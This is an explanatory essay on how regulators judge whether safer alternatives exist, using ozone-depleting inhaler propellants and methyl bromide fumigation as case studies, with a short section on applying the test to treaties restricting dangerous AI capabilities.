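# Judging whether safer alternatives exist: ozone and chemical controls, and what the test could mean for dangerous AI capabilities

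## What an alternatives test asks and where it enters a decision

An alternatives test is the step in a decision about a hazardous substance where someone assesses whether another substance, product or method could do the same job with less harm. Governments run these tests when they ban or restrict chemicals under international treaties, and companies run them when they apply to keep using a chemical that the law would otherwise forbid. The result often determines how quickly a substance is phased out and which users can keep it longest.

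The polyurethane foam in sofas burns readily, so for many years manufacturers mixed in a flame retardant called pentabromodiphenyl ether, or pentaBDE. The chemical slows fires, which helps protect people in the home. But it does not bond to the foam, so it escapes into household dust. It breaks down very slowly, builds up in the bodies of animals and people, and has been found far from where sofas are made. In 2009 the countries that belong to the Stockholm Convention, a treaty on long-lasting pollutants, agreed to eliminate it.

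Before anyone can say whether pentaBDE has a substitute, they have to specify, among other things, the chemical's function (the job it does for its user), and that choice determines much of what a search will find. If the function is to make polyurethane foam slower to ignite, the candidates are mostly other chemicals. If it is to stop a sofa from feeding a house fire, the candidates also include a fire-resistant fabric between the cover and the foam, or a sofa with hardly any foam in it. Specialists call the fabric a not-in-kind alternative because it does the job with a different technology instead of a different substance.

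The answer also depends on which firm has to switch and how soon. A large manufacturer with its own laboratory may be able to make the change in a year, while a workshop that buys its foam ready-made has to take what its supplier offers. A firm with orders to fill next spring can't use even a promising compound if chemists are still testing it.

An alternatives test also depends on how much safer the replacement has to be. *General guidance on considerations related to alternatives and substitutes* (2009), from the Persistent Organic Pollutants Review Committee (POPRC), counts an alternative as safer if it reduces the potential for harm, or if nobody has shown that it meets the Stockholm Convention's screening criteria for a persistent organic pollutant. The second condition is generous, since an untested chemical would satisfy it. But the committee asks for more, including a risk "considerably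 lower" than the old chemical's, and warns against simply trading one hazardous chemical for another, a mistake usually called regrettable substitution.

### The terms

POPRC defines an alternative, or "substitute", as a chemical, material, product, product design, production process, wider system or strategy that can replace the controlled substance "while maintaining an acceptable level of efficacy". The definition sets no number for "acceptable", so a manufacturer who insists on exactly the old performance can rule out every candidate, while a regulator who accepts much less can find many alternatives.

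The committee also defines four qualities that an alternative may have. The table paraphrases them, adds economic feasibility, and applies each to a sofa maker considering a fire-resistant barrier fabric.

| Term | Meaning | What the sofa maker needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Technical feasibility | Whether users can in practice apply an alternative that exists now or that people expect in the foreseeable future | Can the factory sew a barrier layer into this design? |
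| Efficacy | How well the alternative performs, including its limits | Does the finished sofa resist a flame as long as it needs to? |
| Availability | How far the alternative is on the market or ready for immediate use | Can suppliers deliver enough of the fabric this year? |
| Accessibility | How easily a given user can obtain and use it, given geographic, legal or other limits | Does anyone sell it in this country, and on what licence? |
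| Economic feasibility | Whether users can bear the cost of switching, judged by measures such as change in net revenue | Does the sofa still make money? |

An alternative can pass one of these and fail the next. Suppose a firm patents a good barrier fabric, uses it in all the sofas it sells, and refuses to license it. The fabric is on the market, and a rival with the same machines could sew it in, so for the rival it is technically feasible but inaccessible. POPRC treats commercial use by some companies as a good sign that others could follow, but notes that intellectual property, confidential business information or lack of awareness may stop them. A flame retardant still at the research stage may also count as technically feasible, because the definition includes technology that people expect soon, even though nobody can buy it.

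The cost of switching is also hard to estimate, because the price gap between two chemicals is only part of it. The committee also counts new equipment, changes to the production process, and whatever a user loses if the alternative performs worse, and it wants assessors to include costs such as waste disposal, clean-up and health. An alternative is likely to get cheaper as more firms adopt it, so a comparison made at the time of research can overstate the cost of switching.

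### Three regimes

The Montreal Protocol, agreed in 1987, controls the production and consumption of substances that destroy the ozone layer. These include the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once common in refrigerators and spray cans, the halons in fire extinguishers and the fumigant methyl bromide. A later amendment added hydrofluorocarbons, which do not damage the ozone layer but warm the climate. The member countries, called parties, make decisions at a yearly meeting. They get their evidence on substitutes from the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP), whose members serve as individual experts and take no instructions from governments or industry. The panel can recommend for or against a particular exemption request, but its terms of reference bar it from recommending policy.

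The Stockholm Convention, adopted in 2001, controls persistent organic pollutants, which are harmful chemicals that last for years, accumulate in living things and travel long distances. Listing a chemical means adding it to one of the treaty's annexes: Annex A for chemicals that parties must eliminate, Annex B for those they must restrict, and Annex C for those that industry and other sources produce unintentionally. Any party may propose a chemical. The treaty's review committee (POPRC) evaluates the proposal and makes a recommendation, and the Conference of the Parties, made up of all member countries, decides.

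REACH (Registration, Evaluation, Authorisation and Restriction of Chemicals) is a European Union law, in force since 2007, that binds companies directly. Once the EU has put a substance on the authorisation list and a cut-off date has passed, a company needs permission to use it. To apply, the company must submit an analysis of alternatives, in which it assesses possible substitutes for its own use of the substance. Two committees of the European Chemicals Agency give opinions on the application, and the European Commission decides. REACH also allows restrictions, which limit or ban a substance for everyone.

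### Where the test comes in

An alternatives test can enter a decision at four points: when governments decide whether to list a substance, when they choose how to control it, when somebody asks for an exemption, and when that exemption runs out. The consequences are very different at each point, even though the question sounds the same.

Under the Stockholm Convention, POPRC first checks a proposed chemical against the screening criteria and then draws up a risk profile. Neither step depends on whether people could do without the chemical. The committee considers alternatives afterwards, when it evaluates possible control measures. Annex F of the convention, *Information on socio-economic considerations*, lists alternatives among several things to consider, and the committee takes their feasibility and availability into account when deciding whether to recommend listing the chemical. Under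 REACH, by contrast, the EU chooses substances for its authorisation list mainly by their hazards, the volumes in use and how widely those uses spread them, and leaves companies to argue about alternatives later.

The choice of control measure probably matters as much. Countries can ban a substance outright, phase it out over years, confine it to some uses or only require reports on it. If good alternatives exist for nearly every use, a ban with a few exemptions makes sense. If they exist for only a few, a ban would need so many exemptions that a slow phase-out might achieve more. Governments can also revise their choice later. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel's primer for new delegates explains that the parties to the Montreal Protocol must reassess their control measures at least every four years in light of new scientific, environmental, technical and economic information.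 The parties can therefore still tighten the timetable if a substitute reaches the market late.

Once a ban applies, whoever wants to continue a banned use has to justify it. An exemption permits a named use to continue, usually for a limited time. The Montreal Protocol has an essential-use exemption, for uses that society needs and that have no acceptable alternative, and a separate critical-use exemption for methyl bromide, which depends on market disruption and on the alternatives available to the particular user. For exemptions under the Stockholm Convention, POPRC wants a country to explain how its use differs from similar uses where alternatives already work, and to list the sources it searched. If possible, the country should also supply a substitution plan with the steps it will take to develop a viable substitute. The search for alternatives is much narrower at this stage than at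 listing, when the committee asks about a whole use category, such as flame-retardant foam in every chair, sofa and mattress. An exemption may concern only one crop in one region.

The alternatives test is applied again when an exemption is reviewed or renewed. The Montreal Protocol's *Decision IV/25*, which set out the essential-use criteria, also instructs TEAP to consider in its later reports which uses should no longer qualify. Methyl bromide users depend on nominations that their governments may put forward each year. A REACH authorisation has a review period, and a company that wants to continue past it has to update its analysis of alternatives. By then the authorities also have a record of what the user did with the extra years.

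The effect of a missing alternative depends heavily on which of these points it is considered at. If governments treat it as a reason not to list a substance, a single use without an alternative can delay controls on a substance that everyone else could stop using. Governments can instead list the substance and exempt that use, so that only the exempted use continues.

### What "no alternative" means

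A finding of "no alternative" describes the substitutes available at the time of the assessment. The hazard of the substance is a separate question, which regulators have usually settled already. A kilogram of CFC that escapes from an exempted use destroys as much ozone as a kilogram of the same CFC from a forbidden one. Regulators therefore usually grant an exemption with an end date, and the Montreal Protocol allows production for an essential use only if users have also taken the economically feasible steps to limit use and emissions.

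A time limit forces a fresh look at alternatives, though, only if the people who set it are willing to let it expire. In 1994 the parties to the Montreal Protocol exempted laboratory and analytical uses of ozone-depleting substances, at first for two years. They extended the exemption repeatedly and in 2019 made it indefinite, while keeping the right to review it, according to the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel. The reviews had some effect, since the parties removed particular laboratory uses along the way, but the chemicals were as destructive in 2019 as they had been in 1994.

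### Why the question arises for AI

Governments may one day face the same question about a dangerous capability, meaning something an AI model can do that could cause severe harm, such as finding and exploiting software flaws or helping to design pathogens. Treaties prohibiting listed AI capabilities have been proposed, but none is in force. If one were, some legitimate users would object, much as the sofa makers might have. A security team that uses an AI model to find flaws in its own company's software would want to know what else could do that work as well and as soon. There is also a historical reason to take substitutes seriously. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* finds no clear case in which major powers limited work on a powerful weapon or other military technology without already having a substitute for it.

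The proposal closest to a Stockholm-style list is the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* of September 2025, a campaign that the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society manage. It urges governments to reach an international agreement by the end of 2026, and its organisers want any treaty to include "a clear list of prohibitions". The campaign endorses no specific line, but its examples include the uncontrolled release of AI agents that can disrupt critical infrastructure and the deployment of systems that help people develop weapons of mass destruction. The organisers define a red line as a prohibition on something too dangerous to permit "under any circumstances". Read strictly, this definition leaves no room for exemptions, so governments would have to apply an alternatives test earlier, while they were still deciding what to list.

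The Council of Europe's framework convention, the first binding international treaty on AI, does not help much here. The European Union ratified it in May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026), but the red-lines campaigners describe it as essentially technology-neutral.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a treaty that would cap computing power and ban any training run above 10^24 arithmetic operations. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit training according to what the finished system can do, but they point out that nobody can confidently predict this before training it. They concede that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist. The draft allows exceptions to the cap for activities such as self-driving vehicles,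 medical technology and others that the head of the treaty's technical body deems safe. Because the only criterion is safety, a user could not qualify just by showing that no other method would do the job.

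## Asthma inhalers and the essential-use test

Wealthy countries stopped producing and importing CFCs for most purposes at the start of 1996, but some still allowed them in asthma inhalers for more than a decade. A metered-dose inhaler is a small pressurised can that sprays a measured dose of a drug into the mouth, and CFCs were the propellant. Patients exhale nearly all of the CFCs, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) noted in *Use of Ozone-Depleting Substances; Removal of Essential-Use Designations* (2005). Governments kept the inhalers legal because they accepted, year after year, that the replacements were not yet good enough.

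### The conditions in Decision IV/25

The parties to the Montreal Protocol adopted the essential-use test in November 1992, in Decision IV/25. A use counts as essential only if it is necessary for health or safety, or critical for the functioning of society, including cultural and intellectual life. There must also be no available alternative that is technically and economically feasible and acceptable for the environment and health.

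Even an essential use does not automatically qualify for new CFCs. Use and emissions must be limited, and governments may permit production or imports only if existing stocks, including recycled material, cannot supply enough CFCs of the right quality. The stock condition exists because the Protocol controls production and trade but not use, so a manufacturer can use up stockpiled CFCs without permission. The parties later instructed governments to ensure that no inhaler manufacturer kept more than a year's supply in reserve.

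### From the manufacturer to the Meeting of the Parties

Under TEAP's *Handbook on Essential Use Nominations* (2009), a company that wants an exemption must apply through its own government. If officials think the case is good, they send a nomination to the Protocol's secretariat by 31 January. They state how much CFC the company needs and for how long, which alternatives it investigated, why it found them inadequate and how it will limit emissions. For inhalers, they must also break the request down by drug and intended market.

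The secretariat forwards the nomination to TEAP, which gives it to one of its specialist committees. Committee members question experts named by the government and sometimes visit the factory. By 30 April TEAP either recommends the nomination or reports that it is "unable to recommend" it. A working group open to all the parties discusses the report, and the Meeting of the Parties decides later that year and can attach conditions. A two-thirds majority is enough, although according to the FDA the parties had made every such decision up to 2005 by consensus. The government then authorises the company to obtain its share. The company still has to find a willing supplier, because an exemption permits production but does not require it.

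TEAP reviewed the exempted quantities every year and asked every two years whether each use was still essential. By 2009 it had recommended very few uses: inhalers, certain steps in making rocket motors for the Space Shuttle, laboratory work, and one halon for fighting fires in Russia. It had not recommended CFCs for servicing refrigeration equipment or for some medical sprays for conditions other than lung disease.

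### Substitutes for some drugs and some patients

Inhalers met the necessity condition easily. Asthma affects more than 300 million people, and a reliever inhaler can save a life during an attack. Judging the two alternatives was harder. One was the same kind of spray can with a different propellant, and the other was a device with no propellant.

The new propellants were two hydrofluorocarbons, HFC-134a and HFC-227ea. The *2010 Report of the Medical Technical Options Committee* (2010), by TEAP's medical committee, explains that no acceptable HFC was liquid at room temperature, so companies had to develop new manufacturing processes as well as new formulations and components. Health regulators treated each reformulated inhaler much like a new drug and required full clinical trials. A new product typically took about ten years to reach doctors, and the committee estimated the cost of the whole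 changeover at well over $2 billion.

Each drug had to be reformulated separately, so the alternatives arrived one drug at a time. Albuterol (called salbutamol in most of the world), the standard reliever, went on sale in the United States with an HFC propellant in 1996. A table in *The History of Therapeutic Aerosols* lists the launch of ipratropium, another drug that opens the airways, in 2004 and that of the steroid flunisolide in 2006. In 2000, patients who depended on ipratropium still could not get it in an HFC inhaler, although albuterol users had been able to switch for four years.

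Dry-powder inhalers are a not-in-kind alternative, because the patient's own breath draws the drug out. Many people find them easier to use than sprays, which require the patient to press and inhale at the right moment. In some studies, as many as half of patients could not do this efficiently. But powder inhalers need a strong breath, which young children and people having an attack may not manage. By one estimate, up to 30 per cent of elderly patients with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lung disease usually caused by smoking, could not breathe in hard enough through the common models. Damp air also made the powder clump in some older designs. Some drugs were also unavailable in powder inhalers. In 2010, for example, nobody sold a salbutamol powder inhaler in the United States.

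Even so, powder inhalers already provided more than 90 per cent of inhaled treatment in parts of Europe. In India, simple single-dose versions, which poor patients could buy a few doses at a time, provided more than half. These figures could support the argument that CFC inhalers had stopped being essential well before 2010. The UNEP Medical Technical Options Committee accepted that powder inhalers would work for a large proportion of patients, but not for every drug, and not for some patients, including some of the sickest.

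In Argentina, the test's condition on health was an obstacle to a proposed substitute. The company that supplied 60 to 70 per cent of the country's CFC salbutamol inhalers planned to switch to isobutane, a cheap hydrocarbon, with money from the Protocol's fund for developing countries. Isobutane does not damage the ozone layer and would have warmed the climate less than an HFC. The medical committee objected that isobutane might be toxic in combination with drugs like salbutamol, and that showing it was safe would take at least a year of trials in thousands of patients. The committee did not believe the project could deliver a safe inhaler in time.

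In 2009 manufacturers worldwide used about 2,300 tonnes of CFCs in inhalers, and the committee expected them to use about 2,000 tonnes in 2010. Developing countries accounted for some 1,700 tonnes of the 2009 total, and Russia and the United States for most of the rest. CFC products fell from over 60 per cent of metered-dose inhaler sales in 2005 to 30 per cent in 2009. China's use, however, was growing by 15 to 30 per cent a year, and it did not plan to finish its phase-out until 2016.

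### How the parties closed the exemption

Under the 1992 criteria alone, a government could have kept nominating inhalers for as long as some drug or some group of patients lacked a substitute. The parties tightened the terms in stages. In 1997 they required developed countries to submit a strategy for moving to CFC-free inhalers. In 2000, Decision XII/2 stopped companies from relying on the general exemption for new CFC inhalers. Any CFC inhaler that a developed country approved after the end of that year would count as essential only if that particular product met the criteria. The parties defined a product narrowly, by brand or company, active ingredient and strength.

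Progress was still slow, and in 2003 the parties adopted Decision XV/5. From their autumn 2005 meeting onwards, it barred them from authorising any essential-use CFCs for a developed country that had not submitted a plan to end its use of CFC salbutamol inhalers. The plan had to include a date after which the country would stop requesting CFCs for these inhalers. A government that wanted CFCs for a harder case, such as a steroid with no substitute, therefore first had to commit to ending their use for salbutamol, which plainly had substitutes.

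The companies also had to show that they were working on CFC-free versions, give a timetable for each product, and seek approval for the replacements at home and in their export markets. These obligations addressed a weakness in exempting users who have no alternative, since those users may be the only ones able to develop one.

The parties later extended most of these rules to developing countries, whose own CFC phase-out date was 2010. India finished converting its inhaler factories late that year and withdrew its essential-use nomination for 2011.

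### The FDA's definition of an alternative

The United States had to turn all this into domestic law, and the FDA already had a list of essential uses dating from 1978, when it banned CFCs in most aerosol products. The original rule allowed the agency to add uses to the list but gave it no way to take them off. In 2002 the FDA wrote criteria for removal, which are still in force as section 2.125 of title 21 of the federal regulations, published as eCFR's *Use of ozone-depleting substances in foods, drugs, devices, or cosmetics*. They amount to a working definition of "an alternative exists". The FDA can remove a drug when:

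- at least one ozone-safe product with the same active ingredient is on the market, taken by the same route, for the same condition and with approximately the same convenience;
- supplies and production capacity exist, or will exist, at levels that meet patients' needs;
- there are adequate US data on how the product has performed since it went on sale;
- the alternative, together with other available products, adequately serves the patients who medically required the old one.

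If companies sell the CFC version under two or more separate drug approvals, there must be at least two alternatives.

Albuterol fell under the two-product requirement, and in 2005 the FDA found that two HFC inhalers qualified: Proventil HFA, on sale since 1996, and Ventolin HFA, on sale since 2002. A third, from the company IVAX, had reached pharmacies in December 2004. The FDA did not count it because a few months of use was too little to show how it performed in ordinary patients.

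One objector complained that Ventolin HFA was inconvenient because it needed priming, a few test sprays after a period without use. The FDA checked the labels and found that the CFC inhalers needed priming too, after four days or four weeks depending on the brand, compared with two weeks for the HFC inhalers. Another objector said patients could no longer tell whether the can was empty by floating it in water, but the agency replied that the float test had never been accurate. A difference in convenience would matter only if it materially kept patients from taking their medicine.

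Supply was more difficult. The American market needed around 50 million HFC albuterol inhalers a year, and GlaxoSmithKline, which made Ventolin HFA, was producing about 300,000 at its plant in North Carolina. GlaxoSmithKline and 3M, which made Proventil HFA, each promised capacity for 30 million by the end of 2005 and wanted the ban to start then. GlaxoSmithKline and Schering, which marketed Proventil HFA, warned that they would reconsider their expansion if the date were much later. The FDA had seen no construction schedules or training plans behind these promises, so it chose the end of 2008 to leave a margin.

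Dooley (2006), in *The Beat*, reported that by October 2006 some manufacturers had stopped making CFC inhalers while the new ones were still scarce, and that others were reluctant to switch fully while the cheaper CFC inhalers remained on sale. A regulator who waits for enough production capacity before setting a phase-out date may therefore wait a long time. The FDA could set a date before that capacity existed because the criteria included the words "or will exist".

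Price caused the most argument. In early 2004, generic CFC albuterol cost about $13.50 an inhaler and the HFC versions about $39.50, and patents prevented cheaper copies. The FDA estimated that an uninsured patient would pay about $95 more a year. Opponents wanted the agency to wait for generics, and one speaker at its advisory meeting cited research in which higher copayments (the patient's share of the price) cut the use of prescription drugs by up to 32 per cent. The FDA expected albuterol sales to fall by only 1 or 2 per cent, and thought some of that fall would come from people buying fewer spare inhalers.

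The FDA also relied on the manufacturers' assistance schemes, which included 2 million free samples a year and 3 million coupons worth $10 each. A critic calculated that GlaxoSmithKline's main scheme reached about 1.4 per cent of the uninsured patients who needed albuterol. The FDA thought this underestimated the combined effect of the schemes but conceded that they would have to grow. Its finding that the new inhalers would adequately serve patients thus depended partly on charity the companies had promised. The agency could only "strongly recommend" that they direct it to the poorest patients.

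Five years later, FDA's *Use of Ozone-Depleting Substances; Removal of Essential-Use Designation (Flunisolide, etc.)* (2010) ended the essential status of seven other inhaler types because no substantial technical barriers prevented companies from making them without ozone-depleting substances. By that reasoning, an inhaler can lose its exemption if somebody could make a substitute, even if nobody sells one. For albuterol, the FDA had required two alternatives already on sale with a record of use. The later standard makes it harder for a company to keep an exemption by declining to reformulate, but patients may have to switch to a different drug.

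### What patients paid

Harvard Medical School's *Out of Breath and Out of Pocket* describes a study of what happened after the albuterol ban, led by the physician and economist Anupam Jena. The researchers analysed private insurance claims from 2004 to 2010 for more than 140,000 people with asthma in 77 health plans. They tracked how much patients paid out of pocket, how many albuterol prescriptions they filled and how often they needed hospital care.

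The average out-of-pocket cost of a prescription rose from $13.60 in 2004 to $25.00 just after the ban, then fell to $21.00 by the end of 2010. Increased purchases of HFC inhalers offset almost all of the fall in purchases of generic CFC inhalers. The team estimated that each $10 increase in out-of-pocket cost reduced use by 0.92 percentage points among adults and 0.54 among children. It found no effect on hospital admissions, emergency visits or outpatient visits for asthma.

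A before-and-after comparison like this may not separate the effect of the ban from other trends, and albuterol use was already gradually declining during those years. Galbraith, Fung and colleagues (2016) used a comparison group in *Impact of Copayment Changes on Children's Albuterol Inhaler Use and Costs*. They studied children aged 4 to 17 in four health plans. Two plans raised the copayment when albuterol went from generic to branded, and the other two kept it at the generic level. Monthly spending per child using albuterol rose by $6.11 in the plans that raised the copayment and by $0.36 in the others, but the change in albuterol use did not differ significantly between the two groups.

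The FDA's forecast of a small decline was fairly accurate for people with insurance, whose insurers paid part of the price difference. Neither study included people without insurance, who faced the full increase and whose access to the new inhalers had been the main worry. The evidence shows that the HFC inhaler was an accessible alternative for insured patients, but not whether it was accessible to uninsured patients.

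Critics also doubted that the extra cost brought much benefit. Harvard Medical School's account cites an estimate that inhalers produced less than a thousandth of all CFC emissions. The FDA answered that Congress had asked it to decide whether the use was essential, not to calculate how much ozone a ban would save. It added that if the United States kept selling CFC products after adequate substitutes existed, other countries might do the same and weaken the treaty.

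### The second change of propellant

The propellants that replaced CFCs are also greenhouse gases. A kilogram of one of them, HFC-134a, warms the climate about as much as 1,430 kilograms of carbon dioxide. Inhalers that use it still have a much smaller carbon footprint than CFC inhalers did. Rough industry figures in the UNEP Medical Technical Options Committee's report put the footprint of 200 doses at 150 to 200 kilograms of carbon dioxide equivalent for a CFC inhaler, 20 to 30 for an HFC-134a inhaler, and 1.5 to 6 for a dry powder inhaler. The parties have since agreed, in the Kigali Amendment, to phase down HFCs as well, and inhaler companies are changing propellant again.

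Two candidate propellants are in development, according to TEAP's *Report of the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel* (May 2026). One, HFC-152a, is more flammable than HFC-134a, so factories must spend money on fire protection. The other, HFO-1234ze(E), belongs to a newer family of compounds that break down quickly in the air. Neither has shown toxicity in safety studies so far. The first inhaler to use one of them, a treatment for COPD, is on sale in the United Kingdom and also has EU approval. A second company applied for UK approval in December 2025, and at least ten companies are working on products.

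Dry powder inhalers would avoid the propellant problem, and many more kinds are on sale than in the 1990s. Yet spray inhalers still deliver about 70 per cent of all doses worldwide, or 43 billion a year, and 33 billion of those are salbutamol. Salbutamol makes up less than half a per cent of doses from powder inhalers, which also take much longer to fill during manufacture. Replacing sprays with powder would require a lot of new manufacturing capacity, and patients who can't inhale hard enough would need another option.

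This time the old propellant could run short before the new ones are ready. One British company makes almost all the medical-grade HFC for developed countries from industrial HFC-134a. Plants that make the industrial grade usually cannot run below about 60 per cent of capacity, so they are merging or closing as refrigeration and other industries give up HFCs. One major supplier expects limits on HFC-134a in regions such as Europe from 2030. TEAP thinks medical-grade supplies will probably last into the early 2030s, at a higher price. When the FDA judged albuterol in 2005, it did not consider the future supply of CFCs because its criteria covered only the substitutes. A regulator who used the same criteria now could overlook the risk of a propellant shortage, which is the most urgent part of the problem.

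Regulators in different places will also approve inhalers at different times. The FDA asks for laboratory studies and clinical trials that the European Medicines Agency does not require, so an inhaler that counts as available in Europe may not yet be available to American patients. Companies already hold patents on some combinations of drug and propellant, including salbutamol with HFC-152a in Europe and albuterol with HFO-1234ze(E) in the United States.

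The price matters most in poorer countries, where the great majority of asthma deaths occur and cheap salbutamol sprays dominate most markets. Many patients there already cannot afford the steroid inhalers that prevent attacks. TEAP warns that if the new inhalers cost noticeably more than those with HFC-134a, they may not be viable in developing countries until generic propellant suppliers enter the market. Manufacturers in India and China are preparing to make both propellants.

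## Methyl bromide and alternatives available to the user

Methyl bromide is a poisonous gas that farmers inject into soil before planting to kill fungi, weeds and nematodes (tiny worms, some of which attack roots). Ports and flour mills also use it against insects. Californian strawberry growers typically fumigate a whole field, cover it with plastic sheeting to hold the gas in, and plant two to six weeks later. The soil is then clean enough to grow strawberries year after year, with little need to rotate them with less profitable crops.

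Methyl bromide does about 60 per cent as much damage to the ozone layer as the same weight of CFC-11, one of the main CFCs. The parties to the Montreal Protocol agreed that developed countries would stop producing and importing methyl bromide at the start of 2005, and developing countries ten years later. They also allowed exemptions for "critical" uses and wrote a new test for these instead of reusing the one for inhalers.

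### Decision IX/6

The parties adopted the critical-use test in 1997. Under *Decision IX/6* of the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP), a use qualifies only if the nominating party determines that a lack of methyl bromide for that use would cause "a significant market disruption". The party must also determine that no technically and economically feasible alternative is "available to the user", acceptable for the environment and health, and "suitable to the crops and circumstances of the nomination".

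Using methyl bromide on a strawberry field could hardly have met Decision IV/25's condition on health, safety or the functioning of society. Under Decision IX/6, harm to a market was enough, and the government seeking the exemption judged that harm itself. The decision instructs TEAP to review the government's claim about alternatives but not its claim about market disruption. Seven years later, the parties had only invited governments to explain how they had concluded that a market would be disrupted.

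The words "available to the user" are justified because a farmer can't use a fumigant that is illegal in the county, or one that must be applied through drip irrigation if the field is too steep for it. But the wording also gives every applicant a reason to describe its own farm as a special case, and a product that works on many other farms may still count as unavailable there.

The conditions on emissions and existing stocks are much the same as for inhalers. Developed countries must also show that they have research programmes to develop and deploy alternatives and are making "an appropriate effort" to get them approved.

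### How the committee judged a nomination

TEAP gave the work to the Methyl Bromide Technical Options Committee. Its first round of reviews, in 2003, caused so much argument that the parties rewrote the committee's procedures the following year.

UNEP's *Review of the working procedures and terms of reference* defines an alternative as any practice or treatment that can replace methyl bromide. "Existing" alternatives are those that growers somewhere use now or have used. "Potential" alternatives are still under investigation or development. Availability here includes accessibility, so it also depends on regulatory constraints.

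Nominations go through much the same yearly process as those for inhalers. A government that disagrees with TEAP's May recommendation can send more evidence by early August. The committee reports again in October, before the Meeting of the Parties decides.

The burden of proof lies with the nominating country. If it supplies too little information, the committee classes the nomination as "unable to assess" and explains what was missing. But to refuse or cut a nomination, the committee must cite its evidence and indicate where an alternative is technically and economically feasible in similar circumstances. A government that has supplied enough information can therefore reopen the argument by replying, for example, that the comparison farm has different soil.

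Much of the committee's practical power came from its "standard presumptions", default assumptions about how a competent grower would use methyl bromide. The doses in TEAP's 2024 report show how much these could matter. The traditional product was 98 per cent methyl bromide and 2 per cent chloropicrin, another fumigant. A grower who applied 400 kilograms of it per hectare under ordinary plastic put 39.2 grams of methyl bromide on each square metre. A grower who applied 200 kilograms of a half-and-half mixture under a less permeable film put down 10 grams, and the committee cites trials in which that dose worked as well as more than 20 grams under ordinary plastic. The committee could therefore use these presumptions to reduce a nomination a great deal without settling whether any alternative existed. The parties had to approve the presumptions every year, and a presumption did not apply if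 a government showed that it did not fit, for instance because local law prohibited the film.

National registration mattered even more. If an alternative product is not registered in the country, loses its registration, or is restricted nationally or locally, the committee should recommend the exemption, provided no other feasible alternative exists. The procedures state that a government cannot always influence registration. Still, a country's regulators could create the shortage of alternatives that the country then relied on to seek an exemption.

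The last nomination from a developed country was Canada's, for a strawberry nursery on Prince Edward Island. The provincial government would not allow chloropicrin on its own, because the island's drinking water comes from groundwater and its soil is sandy. It did allow a mixture of two-thirds methyl bromide and one-third chloropicrin, which the nursery had used for more than 30 years without any known contamination. Tests since 2015 had found neither chemical in the groundwater. Chloropicrin therefore counted as unavailable to the nursery under Decision IX/6, even though the nursery was already putting it into the ground every year as part of the mixture.

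### A field with invented numbers

Economic feasibility was the hardest criterion to define. According to UNEP's *Methyl Bromide Technical Options Committee* (2004), governments considered a single threshold of $24 per kilogram, weighted by ozone-depleting potential, but did not agree on the figure or the approach. The parties settled for a list of indicators instead. UNEP's *Handbook on Critical Use Nominations for Methyl Bromide* (2005) lists the price of each fumigant, gross and net revenue with and without methyl bromide, and the loss per hectare. The 2004 procedures also include differences in yield, quality and harvest time, and the percentage change in net revenue.

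By 2010 the committee also had a rule of thumb that an alternative is not financially feasible if it reduces a grower's gross margin by more than about 15 to 20 per cent (quoted in Wolverton, 2014, *Retrospective evaluation of costs associated with methyl bromide critical use exemptions*).

The table applies that rule to a hypothetical hectare of strawberries, using only invented figures. The alternative costs $500 more in weeding and fumigation, and the three right-hand columns differ only in how much yield the grower loses.

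| Per hectare (invented figures) | Methyl bromide | Alternative, 2% less yield | Alternative, 5% less yield | Alternative, 10% less yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yield (kg) | 50,000 | 49,000 | 47,500 | 45,000 |
| Gross revenue at $1.50 per kg | $75,000 | $73,500 | $71,250 | $67,500 |
| Growing costs | $30,000 | $30,500 | $30,500 | $30,500 |
| Harvest costs at $0.60 per kg | $30,000 | $29,400 | $28,500 | $27,000 |
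| Net revenue | $15,000 | $13,600 | $12,250 | $10,000 |
| Fall in net revenue | – | 9% | 18% | 33% |
| Loss as a share of the original gross revenue | – | 2% | 4% | 7% |

The alternative is feasible if the grower loses 2 per cent of the crop by using it, doubtful at 5 per cent and infeasible at 10 per cent. Results from field trials of fumigants can easily differ by more than that. The extra $500 affects feasibility far less than the crop loss does.

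The rule is also easier to meet for growers who earn little. If this grower's costs were $10,000 higher, leaving a net revenue of $5,000, the 2 per cent yield loss would reduce that net revenue by 28 per cent, and the same chemical in the same soil would count as infeasible.

The real figures were much starker. For the 2006 to 2008 seasons, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimated that an acre of Californian strawberries earned $5,484 after operating costs with methyl bromide. The best alternative was a mixture of chloropicrin and a fumigant called 1,3-dichloropropene, or 1,3-D. The EPA assumed this mixture would reduce yield by 14 per cent and delay planting, so growers would miss some of the best prices. Net revenue would fall to $702 an acre.

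That loss was 16 per cent of gross revenue but 87 per cent of net revenue, so it matters greatly which figure is compared with the committee's threshold. "Gross margin" normally means revenue minus operating costs, which the EPA called net revenue. Yet for a later season the EPA judged another fumigant, methyl iodide, feasible because growers would lose only 6 per cent of gross revenue. On the earlier budget, a loss of that size would have been about a third of net revenue.

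### The dispute over American strawberries

The United States nominated 10,754 tonnes for 2005, more than all other countries combined. Brian Gareau, a sociologist who attended the treaty's meetings from 2003 to 2006, describes the resulting fight in *Dangerous Holes in Global Environmental Governance* (2008). He reports that the American strawberry industry requested almost 2,500 tonnes for its fields, and that in 2003 the committee recommended none of it. The committee did accept 55 tonnes for producing runners, the young plants that growers buy.

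Jonathan Banks, one of the committee's chairs, told delegates that growers could use much less methyl bromide if they mixed in more chloropicrin while they moved to alternatives, and that growers covered by some nominations had not tried this. The committee also had evidence from 232 demonstration projects in developing countries. The completed projects had found at least one comparably effective alternative for every crop and place they tested, except for ginseng root rot and fresh dates.

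The American delegation said it would treat the committee's report only as a "learning process". It complained that the evidence came from elsewhere, and argued that the committee had to take account of differences in climate and soil between and within countries, because a substitute that works for one user may fail for another. The delegation also pointed to rules that limited the alternatives, above all in California.

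The California rules were a real obstacle. The state divides land into townships of 36 square miles, and growers in most townships could together apply no more than 90,250 pounds of 1,3-D a year. The EPA first assumed that the caps would constrain 47 to 67 per cent of the state's strawberry land. It raised this to between 82 and 94 per cent for later seasons, because it no longer counted on a provision that let some townships exceed the cap. Growers could have treated more land under the cap by applying 1,3-D through drip irrigation, which uses less, but this might have delayed planting by three or four weeks. The EPA also assumed that 10 to 15 per cent of the land was too hilly for drip systems.

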